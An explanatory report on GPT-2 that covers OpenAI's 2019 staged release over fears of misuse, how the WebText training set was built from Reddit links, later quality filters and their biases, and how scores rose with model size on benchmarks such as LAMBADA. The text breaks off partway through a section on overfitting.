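# Data Quality, Scale and Misuse Risk in Early Language Models: GPT-2 and Its Staged Release

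## What GPT-2 was and what OpenAI withheld in February 2019

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue and can therefore write text. OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019. Its writing was unusually fluent. Given two invented sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced nine more paragraphs of a plausible news story, including a named biologist who does not exist. OpenAI feared that people would use such text to deceive others, so it withheld the full model until November 2019. The decision set off a dispute about whether AI researchers should publish everything they build, and the dispute has returned with later, far more capable systems.

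### How a language model produces text

The simplest language model is a table of word pairs. In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, Mitchell (2019) builds one from a sentence by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. The word "the" occurs in it five times, twice before "laws" and once each before "capacity", "new" and "emergence". The table gives "laws" a probability of two in five after "the", and each of the others one in five. The program writes by picking a starting word, choosing the next word according to the table, and repeating. One run produces the title "The Laws Governing the Capacity to Evolve", which Kauffman never wrote.

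A table of pairs takes account of only one preceding word, and its output soon falls apart. GPT-2 works on the same principle with a much longer memory: its prediction can depend on up to 1,024 preceding tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 of them, in which common words have a token to themselves and rare words break into pieces. For a text made of tokens s₁ to sₙ, the model's probability for the whole is the product of its predictions at each step:

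p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The predictions come from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-2's network is a transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The parameters start as random numbers. During training, the program takes a passage from the training text, hides what comes next, and computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to follow. In Mitchell's example, "When it's cold outside, my car has trouble" should lead to a high probability for "starting" and a low one for "frisbee". The program then checks the actual continuation and shifts every parameter slightly to make the right answer a little more probable. After many millions of repetitions, the parameters hold whatever the network has learned about grammar, style and fact. The file containing them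 is called the model's weights, and anyone who has it can run the model.

Researchers measure the quality of a model's predictions by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual token or word. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely options.

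A finished model yields only probabilities, so a program that writes with it needs a rule for choosing. Suppose the probabilities after the car sentence are 0.6 for "starting", 0.2 for "running" and 0.1 for "moving", with the last 0.1 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary. Always taking the likeliest token tends to produce dull, repetitive text, while drawing from the whole list now and then brings in nonsense. Sampling methods steer between the two:

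- Temperature sharpens or flattens the odds before the draw. At a temperature of 1 they stay as they are; at 0.5 the three-to-one preference for "starting" over "running" becomes nine to one.
- Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens and discards the others. With k = 2, only "starting" and "running" remain, at 0.75 and 0.25.
- Nucleus sampling, which researchers proposed a little later in 2019, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With a total of 0.9, the first three survive.

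Because the choice is partly random, the same prompt gives a different text each time, and some are much better than others. This matters when judging GPT-2's published samples, which OpenAI produced with top-k sampling and picked by hand. The unicorn story took ten attempts.

A text predictor can be used for a particular task in two ways. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews to produce a model that could write a review for a given product category and star rating. Zero-shot use involves no further training; the user presents the task as a text to continue, for instance by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article, since on the web a summary usually follows it.

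### The four models

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described GPT-2 as a "direct scale-up" of GPT, OpenAI's 2018 model, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the training data. The training data, WebText, was 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links that Reddit users had upvoted.

GPT-2 was a family of four models trained on WebText. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues published the same day, used the name GPT-2 only for the largest. It gave the sizes as 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million parameters. OpenAI later added a note to its code repository saying that these counts were wrong, and this report uses the corrected figures.

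| Model | Name in the original paper | Layers | Status on 14 February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 117M | 12 | Released |
| 355M | 345M | 24 | Withheld |
| 774M | 762M | 36 | Withheld |
| 1.5B | 1542M | 48 | Withheld |

The smallest GPT-2 model was the same size as GPT, and the 355M model was the same size as the largest version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model. Only the 774M and 1.5B models were larger than these earlier models.

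Radford and colleagues tested the 1.5B model zero-shot on eight standard language modeling datasets. It beat the best published results on seven, including those of models trained on the same kind of text. It improved most on LAMBADA, lowering the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6. In that test, the model must predict the last word of a passage, which a human reader would need at least 50 tokens of context to do.

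GPT-2 performed poorly on practical tasks. Its summaries of news articles scored barely above three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues judged its zero-shot performance far from usable in practice. By OpenAI's own estimate, the model wrote a reasonable sample about half the time on subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and did worse on technical ones. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. The worry in February 2019 was therefore about a system that could sometimes write convincingly on familiar subjects but had no means of checking whether what it wrote was true.

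### What OpenAI published and what it kept

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published the paper, the 124M model and the code for sampling from it. It withheld the three larger models, the WebText dataset and the training code. Another laboratory could repeat the work from the paper alone, but it would have to gather its own web pages and pay for its own computing.

A few journalists got to use the large model. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opens with the model's story about an accidental missile launch, written from a one-line prompt. Reporters at *The Guardian* also tried the model. According to Fortune (2025), selected news outlets had limited access to a demonstration version. Some academics resented this because they could not examine the model themselves.

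OpenAI named four malicious uses that it could imagine:

- generating misleading news articles;
- impersonating other people online;
- automating abusive or faked content for social media;
- automating spam and phishing, that is, messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

All of these existed long before 2019, but OpenAI argued that its results, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, implied that fake content and disinformation campaigns were becoming cheaper to produce. It offered no evidence that anyone had yet misused a language model in these ways, and it also listed benefits, including writing assistants and better speech recognition. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the technology could be used for disinformation or propaganda once it matured, which he estimated would take one or two years.

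OpenAI did not expect to keep the model secret for long, since other researchers had the skill to reproduce and publish it. It believed that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. OpenAI promised to return to the subject in six months, and in May it began releasing the larger models one at a time.

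The announcement described this as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and OpenAI admitted it was unsure the decision was right. Responsible disclosure is a term from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product tells the manufacturer privately, and makes it public after there has been time to repair it. The digital rights group EFF objected that the comparison fails because convincing fake text has no manufacturer to repair it.

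Laboratories had withheld models and code before, usually without comment. In an interview recorded on the day of the announcement, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*, Miles Brundage of OpenAI's policy team said this decision was different because OpenAI had explicitly based it on the risk of misuse and had explained it publicly to start a debate.

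### Where "too dangerous to release" came from

The phrase "too dangerous to release" comes from press coverage in the days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, and does not appear in the announcement. Most people who have heard of GPT-2 know it by this phrase and attribute the phrase to OpenAI. The headline of Cockburn's (2019) report for *The Independent* on 15 February, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, made the same attribution, but none of the OpenAI statements the article quotes contains the phrase. The full headline of Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator*, published the same week, also ends with it. Other reporters did not use it, as the headline in MIT Technology Review shows.

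The Next Web traced the headlines to an email that OpenAI had sent to selected journalists under embargo. Roughly half of the email dealt with the new model and half with the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and reporters conflated the two. OpenAI later explained that it had only been unable to rule out that GPT-2 was dangerous, whereas the headlines had reported the danger as established. It said it was more concerned about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

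OpenAI was partly responsible for the misunderstanding because it had chosen to lead with the risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clark compared this to a lawn mower company opening its press campaign by telling everyone that the mower leaks a little oil. Journalists thought the harms of AI received too little coverage. Clark hoped that giving them such a story would lead to a better discussion, but much of the discussion that followed was about the headlines.

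Journalists still attribute the phrase "too dangerous to release" to OpenAI, despite the corrections. In April 2026 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* then printed the phrase in quotation marks as OpenAI's own declaration of 2019. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* likewise named GPT-2 as the last system that a major developer had deemed too dangerous for the public. OpenAI had presented its decision as a precaution under uncertainty, and whether that was sensible depends on what it could have known at the time and on the drawbacks of the delay. Readers who take the phrase for OpenAI's claim will instead conclude that the company made a confident prediction that failed.

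### Fluency and risk

Two questions run through the whole subject: what made GPT-2's text fluent, and what made the fluency risky?

People disagreed about the risk from the first day. Brundage stressed speed and quantity, since the model wrote coherent text far faster than any person could, and a model is easy to copy once it exists. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that nobody needs AI to create fake news because people can easily do it themselves. Both can be right, but they differ on the marginal risk, which is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

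A test by Mitchell later in 2019 gives some idea of what the tool could add. Mitchell typed the false statement that vaccines cause autism into a public demonstration of the 774M model. The model produced a confident passage in the same vein, ending with links to two real scientific papers that had nothing to do with vaccines or autism. The passage took several tries to get and contradicted itself partway through, so someone who wanted to publish it would still have had to select and edit.

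The risk also depends on what made GPT-2 fluent. If its fluency came mainly from its size, only organisations with a great deal of computing power could build a similar model, and withholding it would delay others for longer. If the fluency owed much to well-chosen training text, a smaller group with a good collection of web pages could come close.

GPT-2 alone is not enough to decide between these, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The 1.5B model had about twelve times as many parameters as GPT and was trained on more than ten times as much text. OpenAI had trained GPT on unpublished books, but it trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had recommended. Radford and colleagues also made smaller changes, doubling the number of tokens that the model could take into account, enlarging the vocabulary and rearranging parts of the network.

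Comparing the four GPT-2 models with one another isolates only the effect of size, because all four learned from WebText. Comparing the 124M model with GPT holds size constant, but the amount and kind of text both change, and the paper's tables of zero-shot results do not include GPT anyway. Isolating the effect of the choice of pages would require another model of equal size, trained on 40 GB of unfiltered pages from an archive such as Common Crawl. Radford and colleagues tried Common Crawl in early experiments and noted that many of its documents were unintelligible, but they published no such comparison. Even a full set of comparisons might not separate the effects neatly, since a large model may gain more from good text than a small one does.

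## How GPT-2's training text was selected for quality

Most language models before GPT-2 were trained on a single kind of text, such as news articles, Wikipedia or novels. Radford and colleagues wanted a large and varied collection because they expected a model to learn tasks from examples that occur naturally in writing. For instance, a web page that quotes a French sentence and then translates it gives the model an example of translation. The web has many such pages, but also a great deal of low-quality text. Checking a whole archive by hand would have been too expensive, so OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had recommended.

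### How OpenAI built WebText

Reddit is a discussion site where people post links and vote on one another's posts. OpenAI collected every link from Reddit to an outside page with at least 3 karma, which is a post's upvotes minus its downvotes. A post could reach that score with only a few upvotes, and some voters may have judged the headline without opening the page. Radford and colleagues treated the score only as a rough sign that other users had found the link interesting, educational or funny.

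This produced 45 million links. Two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, then extracted the text from each page's HTML, the code that also holds its menus and layout. OpenAI left out links created after December 2017, removed duplicates and cleaned the rest with rules that the paper does not describe. It also removed pages in other languages, keeping a document only if at least half of it was in English, according to OpenAI's later report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Slightly more than 8 million documents remained, containing 40 GB of text, an average of about 5,000 characters per document.

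OpenAI also removed every Wikipedia page because many tests of language models use passages from Wikipedia, and a model that had already seen them in training would get a misleadingly high score. Radford and colleagues still found some overlap between WebText and the test sets of six common datasets. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in those test sets also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% that appeared in the datasets' own training text.

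OpenAI never published WebText in full, but it released a sample and a list of the 1,000 largest sources. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Google and Archive.org were the largest. The rest of the top ten were four news organisations (*The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Guardian* and the BBC), the blog hosts Blogspot and Wordpress, GitHub and Wikia. The auction site eBay came next, then Pastebin, where people paste raw text of any kind, both ahead of CNN. The pages that Reddit users recommended therefore included news, personal blogs, programming projects, fan encyclopedias and items for sale.

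### Why OpenAI did not use Common Crawl

OpenAI chose not to train GPT-2 on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive was many orders of magnitude larger than the collections researchers then used to train language models, but it is deliberately uncurated (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). Radford and colleagues cited their own early trials and the work of two Google researchers, who had found many of its documents to be "mostly unintelligible".

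The Google paper, *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (Trinh and Le, 2018), supports a narrower claim than this. Trinh and Le used language models to answer questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the program must work out what "it" refers to. The program replaces "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and picks the version the model gives the higher probability.

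Trinh and Le ranked Common Crawl documents by the word sequences they shared with the test questions and kept the top 0.1% for training, nearly a million documents. Most of these were stories. A single model trained on them answered 62.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.5% for an ensemble of ten models trained on four other collections.

The unintelligible documents ranked at the bottom. Trinh and Le reported a large number of them but not their share of the archive. They also counted documents whose words were missing from their models' vocabulary, which could include good pages in other languages. Common Crawl came fourth of the five training collections they compared, behind a collection of old books, a set of passages written for reading tests, and the stories. It did better than a standard collection of news sentences, whose shuffled order may partly explain their poor showing.

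Radford and colleagues decided against Trinh and Le's method of keeping only the Common Crawl pages that most resembled a test, because that would have meant deciding in advance what the model was for.

### Three meanings of "quality"

OpenAI said in a footnote to its announcement that human selection had given WebText higher quality than Common Crawl, but it did not define quality or report a measurement of it. "Quality" can refer to at least three properties, and a dataset can have any one of them without the others.

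The most obvious kind of quality is clean prose, meaning complete sentences without garbled characters, leftover menus or the same legal notice repeated thousands of times. Wikipedia and newspaper archives both have it. A second kind is human selection, which means that somebody thought a page was worth sharing. An eBay listing in WebText had passed that test, though few people would call it good writing. A third kind is variety of subject, and an unfiltered crawl of the web may have more of it than any chosen collection.

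Trinh and Le's experiments suggest that variety in the training text matters a good deal. Ten models trained on a mixture of collections did better together than the same ten trained on any single collection, including the stories picked to match the test.

The 1.5B GPT-2 model could translate a little between English and French, although OpenAI had removed French pages from WebText. Radford and colleagues ran a language detector over the collection and found only about 10 MB of French, roughly 500 times less than earlier researchers had used to train translation systems without paired texts. The paper quotes passages from which the model could have learned to translate. In one, a man says that he hates the word "perfume" and that it is somewhat better in French, "parfum". In another, a news report quotes a Canadian politician's post in French and then gives the English.

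GPT-2's translation results were modest. On BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one, it scored 11.5 from French into English. This beat several earlier systems that had also learned without paired texts, but the best such system scored 33.5. From English into French, GPT-2 scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent. Radford and colleagues attributed the higher score into English to the model's strong command of English. Someone filtering for clean English would have had no reason to keep the small amount of French in the training text, and a strict filter might have removed it.

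WebText's variety had limits. OpenAI estimated that the model succeeded much more often on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit, than on technical ones. Cleaner text would not have fixed this, because even an excellent article on protein chemistry was left out unless someone had posted it on Reddit and a few others had liked it. WebText did include technical writing, with GitHub and the US National Institutes of Health both among its twenty largest sources, but any one specialised subject would have had few pages.

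None of this shows how much selecting pages for quality contributed to GPT-2's fluency, since Radford and colleagues never trained a model of the same size on lower-quality text. The translation result doesn't show this either, because a model trained on unfiltered pages would probably have seen much more French.

### How Reddit's choices became a standard

For GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, OpenAI needed more text than Reddit links could supply. It went back to Common Crawl and trained a program to find the pages that most resembled text OpenAI already trusted. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes the method.

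The program was a classifier, which sorts items into two groups after seeing examples of each. OpenAI's examples of good text came from WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books. Its examples of ordinary text were unfiltered pages from Common Crawl. The classifier used the words on a page to compute a score between 0 and 1, and a high score meant that the page looked more like the good examples. Whether the page was true or well argued affected the score only through the choice of words.

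OpenAI did not simply discard everything below a certain score. For each page, a program drew a random number and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. The numbers came from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large. With OpenAI's setting, the probability of keeping a page with score s works out as:

P(keep) = (2 − s)⁻⁹

OpenAI always kept pages that scored 1. A page that scored 0.9 had a 42% chance of being kept, one that scored 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one that scored 0 had a 0.2% chance. This let in some text unlike the trusted collections. OpenAI chose these probabilities to match the distribution of scores on WebText. Filtering and deduplication reduced 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB.

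WebText also went into GPT-3 directly, in an expanded version. OpenAI drew more often on the collections it considered better, so the share of each in training differed from its share of the text:

| Collection | Tokens (billions) | Share of training | Average times each token was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| Expanded WebText | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books, first collection | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
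| Books, second collection | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

The expanded WebText made up about 4% of the tokens in GPT-3's dataset but 22% of the text used in training. Reddit votes therefore influenced GPT-3 both through these pages and through the classifier's standard for a good page. Wikipedia, which OpenAI had kept out of WebText, was now both an example of good text and the collection repeated most often in training.

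Other researchers adopted the method. *The Pile* (2021), an 800 GB public collection of text, used it to filter pages from Common Crawl. Its builders took their good examples only from a public copy of WebText, after finding that a wider choice made little difference. They set the filter's strictness by the amount of text they needed, and kept about 24% of the pages. Radford and colleagues had introduced the 3-karma rule as a starting point, because reading a full crawl by hand would have been too expensive. Two years later, researchers were using similarity to pages chosen by that rule as a general test of quality.

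### Whose writing gets a high score

A filter that selects text for its similarity to a trusted sample also favors writers who are similar to the people who wrote that sample. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) argue in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that any choice of "high quality" text involves a language ideology, a set of mostly unspoken assumptions about whose language is better.

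In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29 years old. In the public copy of WebText, 1% of the web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the ten largest domains were nearly all British and North American news outlets. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that mainstream news made up the overwhelming majority of the copy. Their table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the ten largest domains supplied only about 11% of the documents. OpenAI's list of domains in the original WebText also ranks Google, Archive.org, Blogspot and GitHub above any newspaper.

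Their main experiment tested the GPT-3 filter. OpenAI had not published it, so they built a replica from the description, using the public copy of WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as good examples. On new text, the replica distinguished between these sources and ordinary Common Crawl pages with 91.7% accuracy. They then ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers cover similar subjects across the country, and each can be matched to census figures for its area.

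Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of an article added 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points.

Location and wealth made a smaller difference. Gururangan and colleagues compared 968 schools, estimating the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Any one of the following went with a rise of about 1 percentage point in a school's average score:

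- an urban share of the county's population 14 points higher;
- a share of college graduates among local adults 17 points higher;
- home values twice as high;
- four times as many students.

By the same estimates, these effects would together put a school in a wholly urban county, in an area with 60% graduates, about 11 points above a school in a wholly rural county, in an area with 20% graduates and homes worth a quarter as much. But the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. School newspapers are also an unusual kind of writing, so the result may not hold for social media or ordinary websites.

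Gururangan and colleagues then checked the scores against other ideas of quality. Scores did not differ significantly between about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. In 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores were only weakly correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12) and depended far more on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored especially high. Poetry and plays that won the Pulitzer Prize scored lower than prize-winning non-fiction and self-published novels.

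The result on reliability is the most relevant to misuse. A filter of this kind can select text that reads like news without selecting for accuracy, and a model trained on that text may learn to write like a journalist whether or not what it writes is true. GPT-2's training pages were selected using Reddit votes instead of this filter, but that method did not test for accuracy either.

### Judging a filter by the model it produces

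One could reply to Gururangan and colleagues that a filter is meant to produce a better model, not to select for literary merit or fair representation. By that standard, the filter has worked if a model trained on the filtered text performs better, regardless of how the filter treated school newspapers. OpenAI reported that its filter improved GPT-3's predictions on several kinds of text from outside the training collections, though it gave no figures. Gururangan and colleagues trained no language models, so their results cannot show that the filter made any model worse.

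The reply is reasonable, but a filter can also fail by this standard. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao trained models on Common Crawl text that had passed a similar filter at different levels of strictness, and the strictest filtering made them worse at practical tasks. This is probably because resemblance to WebText is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Removing obvious rubbish improves the collection, but a very strict filter also removes useful pages that don't resemble WebText.

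The reply also does not settle which abilities matter. A model can do well on exam questions but handle informal writing or a regional dialect badly, and choosing a filter by exam results would not reveal the problem. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no collection of text is truly general-purpose, and that developers should state what they select and why. In 2024, the Mozilla Foundation found little reflection on these choices and described the filters behind popular versions of Common Crawl as simplistic. It also noted that *The New York Times*, the fifth-largest source in WebText, was among the sites blocking Common Crawl from collecting most or all of their pages.

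Developers have since adopted stricter classifiers that use different criteria for quality. For example, the well-known dataset FineWeb-Edu favours educational text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at the chip maker NVIDIA, report that recent datasets of this kind brought large gains on standard tests but discarded 90% of the text. That leaves too little for the longest training runs, such as the 15 trillion tokens used for Meta's Llama 3.1. To address this, they combined several classifiers, relied less on hand-written rules and had a program rephrase some of the text. A model trained on the best part of the resulting collection scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, than one trained on a leading rival dataset. Combining classifiers would add little if they all picked the same pages, so one classifier may reject a page that another would keep.

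## What a larger model added when the training text stayed the same

GPT-2's four models show fairly cleanly what size adds, because they share a vocabulary, a basic design and the same training text. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that comparisons across model families mix size with training data. Claims about size therefore need a test within one family, and researchers still use GPT-2 for this. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), a study of human reading times, includes the 124M, 774M and 1.5B models.

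The larger models have more layers, which are the successive stages of arithmetic that each token passes through. They also use more values to represent a token at each stage, from 768 in the smallest model to 1,600 in the largest.

### What LAMBADA and WikiText-103 measure

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of passages from unpublished novels. In *The LAMBADA dataset*, Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) used human guessers to select the passages. They kept a passage only if two people in turn guessed the word from the full passage and none of up to ten others, with three guesses each, guessed it from the final sentence alone. About one passage in 25 met these conditions.

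In one passage, the narrator begs Sergei not to put a set of chains on her. In the final sentence Sergei puts something down, and the missing last word is "chains". From that sentence alone, the word could as easily be "gun" or "telephone". More than 80% of the passages contain the answer somewhere earlier, so much of the test is keeping track of the people and objects in a story. None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tried in 2016 got more than 1% right.

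WikiText-103 consists of Wikipedia articles that the site's editors rated "Good" or "Featured". *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) introduced it because the usual test collection had a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, and a larger collection had its sentences in random order. The model has to predict every word of 60 complete articles, including many rare names. GPT-2 was at a disadvantage because OpenAI had removed Wikipedia from WebText, while the best earlier system had trained on WikiText-103's own training articles.

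Radford and colleagues reported these zero-shot results:

| Model | Layers | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 12 | 45.99% | 35.13 | 37.50 |
| 355M | 24 | 55.48% | 15.60 | 26.37 |
| 774M | 36 | 60.12% | 10.87 | 22.05 |
| 1.5B | 48 | 63.24% | 8.63 | 17.48 |
| Best earlier result | | 59.23% | 99.8 | 18.3 |

The larger model, with twelve times as many parameters, had a quarter of the smaller model's perplexity on LAMBADA and less than half on WikiText-103. Accuracy, unlike perplexity, measures only how often the model's first choice was the right word.

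The smallest model was no larger than GPT, yet its LAMBADA perplexity was already about a third of the previous record. Size cannot explain that part of the improvement. WebText may explain it, but so may the transformer design, since a different kind of network set the earlier record. On WikiText-103, the smallest model did far worse than the best earlier system, and only the 1.5B model beat that system.

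*Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) compared the four models again on WikiText-2, which has the same test articles as WikiText-103 but less training text, and estimated how far each smaller model fell short of the 1.5B model. The shortfall shrank with each increase in size. The error ranges around the three estimates did not overlap, so chance does not explain the ranking.

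Copying from the training text does not explain much either. When Radford and colleagues left out every LAMBADA passage that shared an eight-word sequence with WebText, the largest model's accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

### The gain from each doubling

Radford and colleagues wrote that a larger model improves performance "in a log-linear fashion across tasks". Log-linear means each doubling of the parameters adds the same amount to the score. The LAMBADA figures allow a rough check, but the parameter count grows by a different factor from one model to the next, so the gains first have to be converted to gains per doubling.

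The 355M model has 2.86 times as many parameters as the 124M model, or about 1.5 doublings. Its accuracy is 9.49 points higher, or about 6 points per doubling.

| Step | Doublings | Points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M to 355M | 1.5 | 9.49 | about 6 |
| 355M to 774M | 1.1 | 4.64 | about 4 |
| 774M to 1.5B | 1.0 | 3.12 | about 3 |

On this measure the improvement was slower than log-linear, since the gain per doubling halved over the range. WikiText-103 perplexity, by contrast, fell by about 21%, 15% and 21% per doubling, with no sign of slowing. On the Children's Book Test, in which the model picks a missing word from ten options, the 1.5B model did slightly worse than the 774M model on common nouns (93.30% against 93.45%). Log-linear is therefore a loose description of the general trend. Radford and colleagues called their results much noisier across tasks than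 those of earlier studies of model size.

Accuracy has to slow down eventually because it cannot exceed 100%. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and found that accuracy on many tests follows an S-shaped curve. Their formula is:

−log Q = A / C^α

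Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, C is the computation used in training, and A and α are constants fitted to each test. Under this formula, a steadily improving model gains accuracy at an increasing rate while its scores are low and at a decreasing rate once they are high. The formula was less exact for LAMBADA than for most of the tests, and its predictions of larger models' accuracy were off by 2.6 points on average. The formula assumes that the training text grows along with the model. GPT-2's text stayed the same, and *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that returns diminish when only one of the two grows.

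Later families of models show the same slowdown on LAMBADA over a wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the accuracy of DeepMind's Gopher family rose by about 6 points per doubling of parameters between 117 million and 1.4 billion, by under 3 points from there to 7.1 billion, and by about 1 point from there to 280 billion. In *Pythia* (2023), which describes a family built for comparisons of this kind, scores rose by about 9 points per doubling between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters and by about 3 from there to 12 billion.

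By 2020, some researchers had suggested that larger models were bringing diminishing returns on LAMBADA, citing a doubling in size that had added only 1.5 points. OpenAI responded in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and scored 76.2% zero-shot. That is 13 points above GPT-2 after nearly seven doublings, or about 2 points per doubling, so accuracy was still rising but more slowly than before. This comparison isolates the effect of size less well than the one between GPT-2 models, because GPT-3 was trained on different text. OpenAI estimated that this text included 57% of the LAMBADA test passages, which *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) cites as a likely reason for GPT-3's high scores.

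### How far LAMBADA scores depend on the scoring

The 1.5B model first scored 52.66%. Most of its wrong answers were words that could continue the sentence but not end it, because the model had no indication that the next word was the last. Radford and colleagues then excluded very common words such as "the" from its answers, which raised the score to the 63.24% shown in the table.

The effect of size is much more dependable than any single score. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the figures. A user named david5819, in *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, ran the smallest model through a standard testing program and got 32.6% instead of 45.99%. *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (2022) scored the smallest and largest models on 500 passages under four sets of rules. The largest model's accuracy ranged from 41.6% to 71%, but it beat the smallest by 14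 to 19 points under every set.

Part of that effect comes from how well a model uses distant words. Whitammer, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, had a model predict the next word twice, once from the full text and once from only the last few tokens. They then favoured words that the full text made more likely:

new score = (probability from full text)^1.5 ÷ (probability from recent text)^0.5

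In one example, a sentence says that ballad metre is more conversational than "common", and the next word should be "metre". The model ranked "metre" thirteenth, with a probability of 0.6%, and put "sense" first. But when the model was given only the recent words, "metre" was thousands of times less likely, so the formula moved it to first place, with a probability of 16.2%.

On LAMBADA, this method raised the 355M model's accuracy from 57.3% to 73.5% without further training. The smallest GPT-2 model using the method beat a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model that did not use it. The small models had evidently learned more about distant words than their usual predictions showed. Larger models needed less correction, which suggests that one benefit of size was better use of earlier text. This probably helps a long passage stay on its subject, although LAMBADA tests only the prediction of single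 words.

### Facts, summaries and translation

The larger model could also recall more facts. Radford and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into Google. The 1.5B model answered 4.1% correctly, 5.3 times as many as the smallest model. The smallest did no better than the 1.0% scored by a program that gives the most common answer to each type of question, such as "who" or "where". Radford and colleagues concluded that having too few parameters was a major reason earlier neural networks had done poorly on such questions.

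The questions were hard without reference material. Alec Radford tried 100 of them and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count. Systems that could search documents for the answer got 30 to 50%. GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and Wikipedia in its training text, later got 14.6% zero-shot.

The probability the largest GPT-2 model assigned to its answers was some guide to their accuracy. Among the 1% of questions where this probability was highest, the model answered 63.1% correctly. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, but wrongly named California as the largest American state by land area, with a probability of 59%.

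The 1.5B model did much better on reading comprehension, where the answer is in a document it has just been given. It scored 55 on a scale that measures overlap with the correct answers, compared with 89 for people. That score equalled or beat those of three out of four systems trained on more than 127,000 example questions. Radford and colleagues found that the model often relied on simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

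The model's news summaries scored 21.4 for word overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article and 31.6 for its first three. They often got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash. The score dropped to 15.0 without the prompt "TL;DR:", so the model had learned roughly what a summary is. It also translated far worse than specialised systems. Radford and colleagues observed that language models generally began to beat trivial methods on question answering and translation only once they were large enough.

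### Why a larger model would probably have done better still

A model overfits if it learns the particular passages in its training text so closely that it predicts them much better than new text of the same kind. It underfits if it has not yet learned all the patterns it could learn from the training text.

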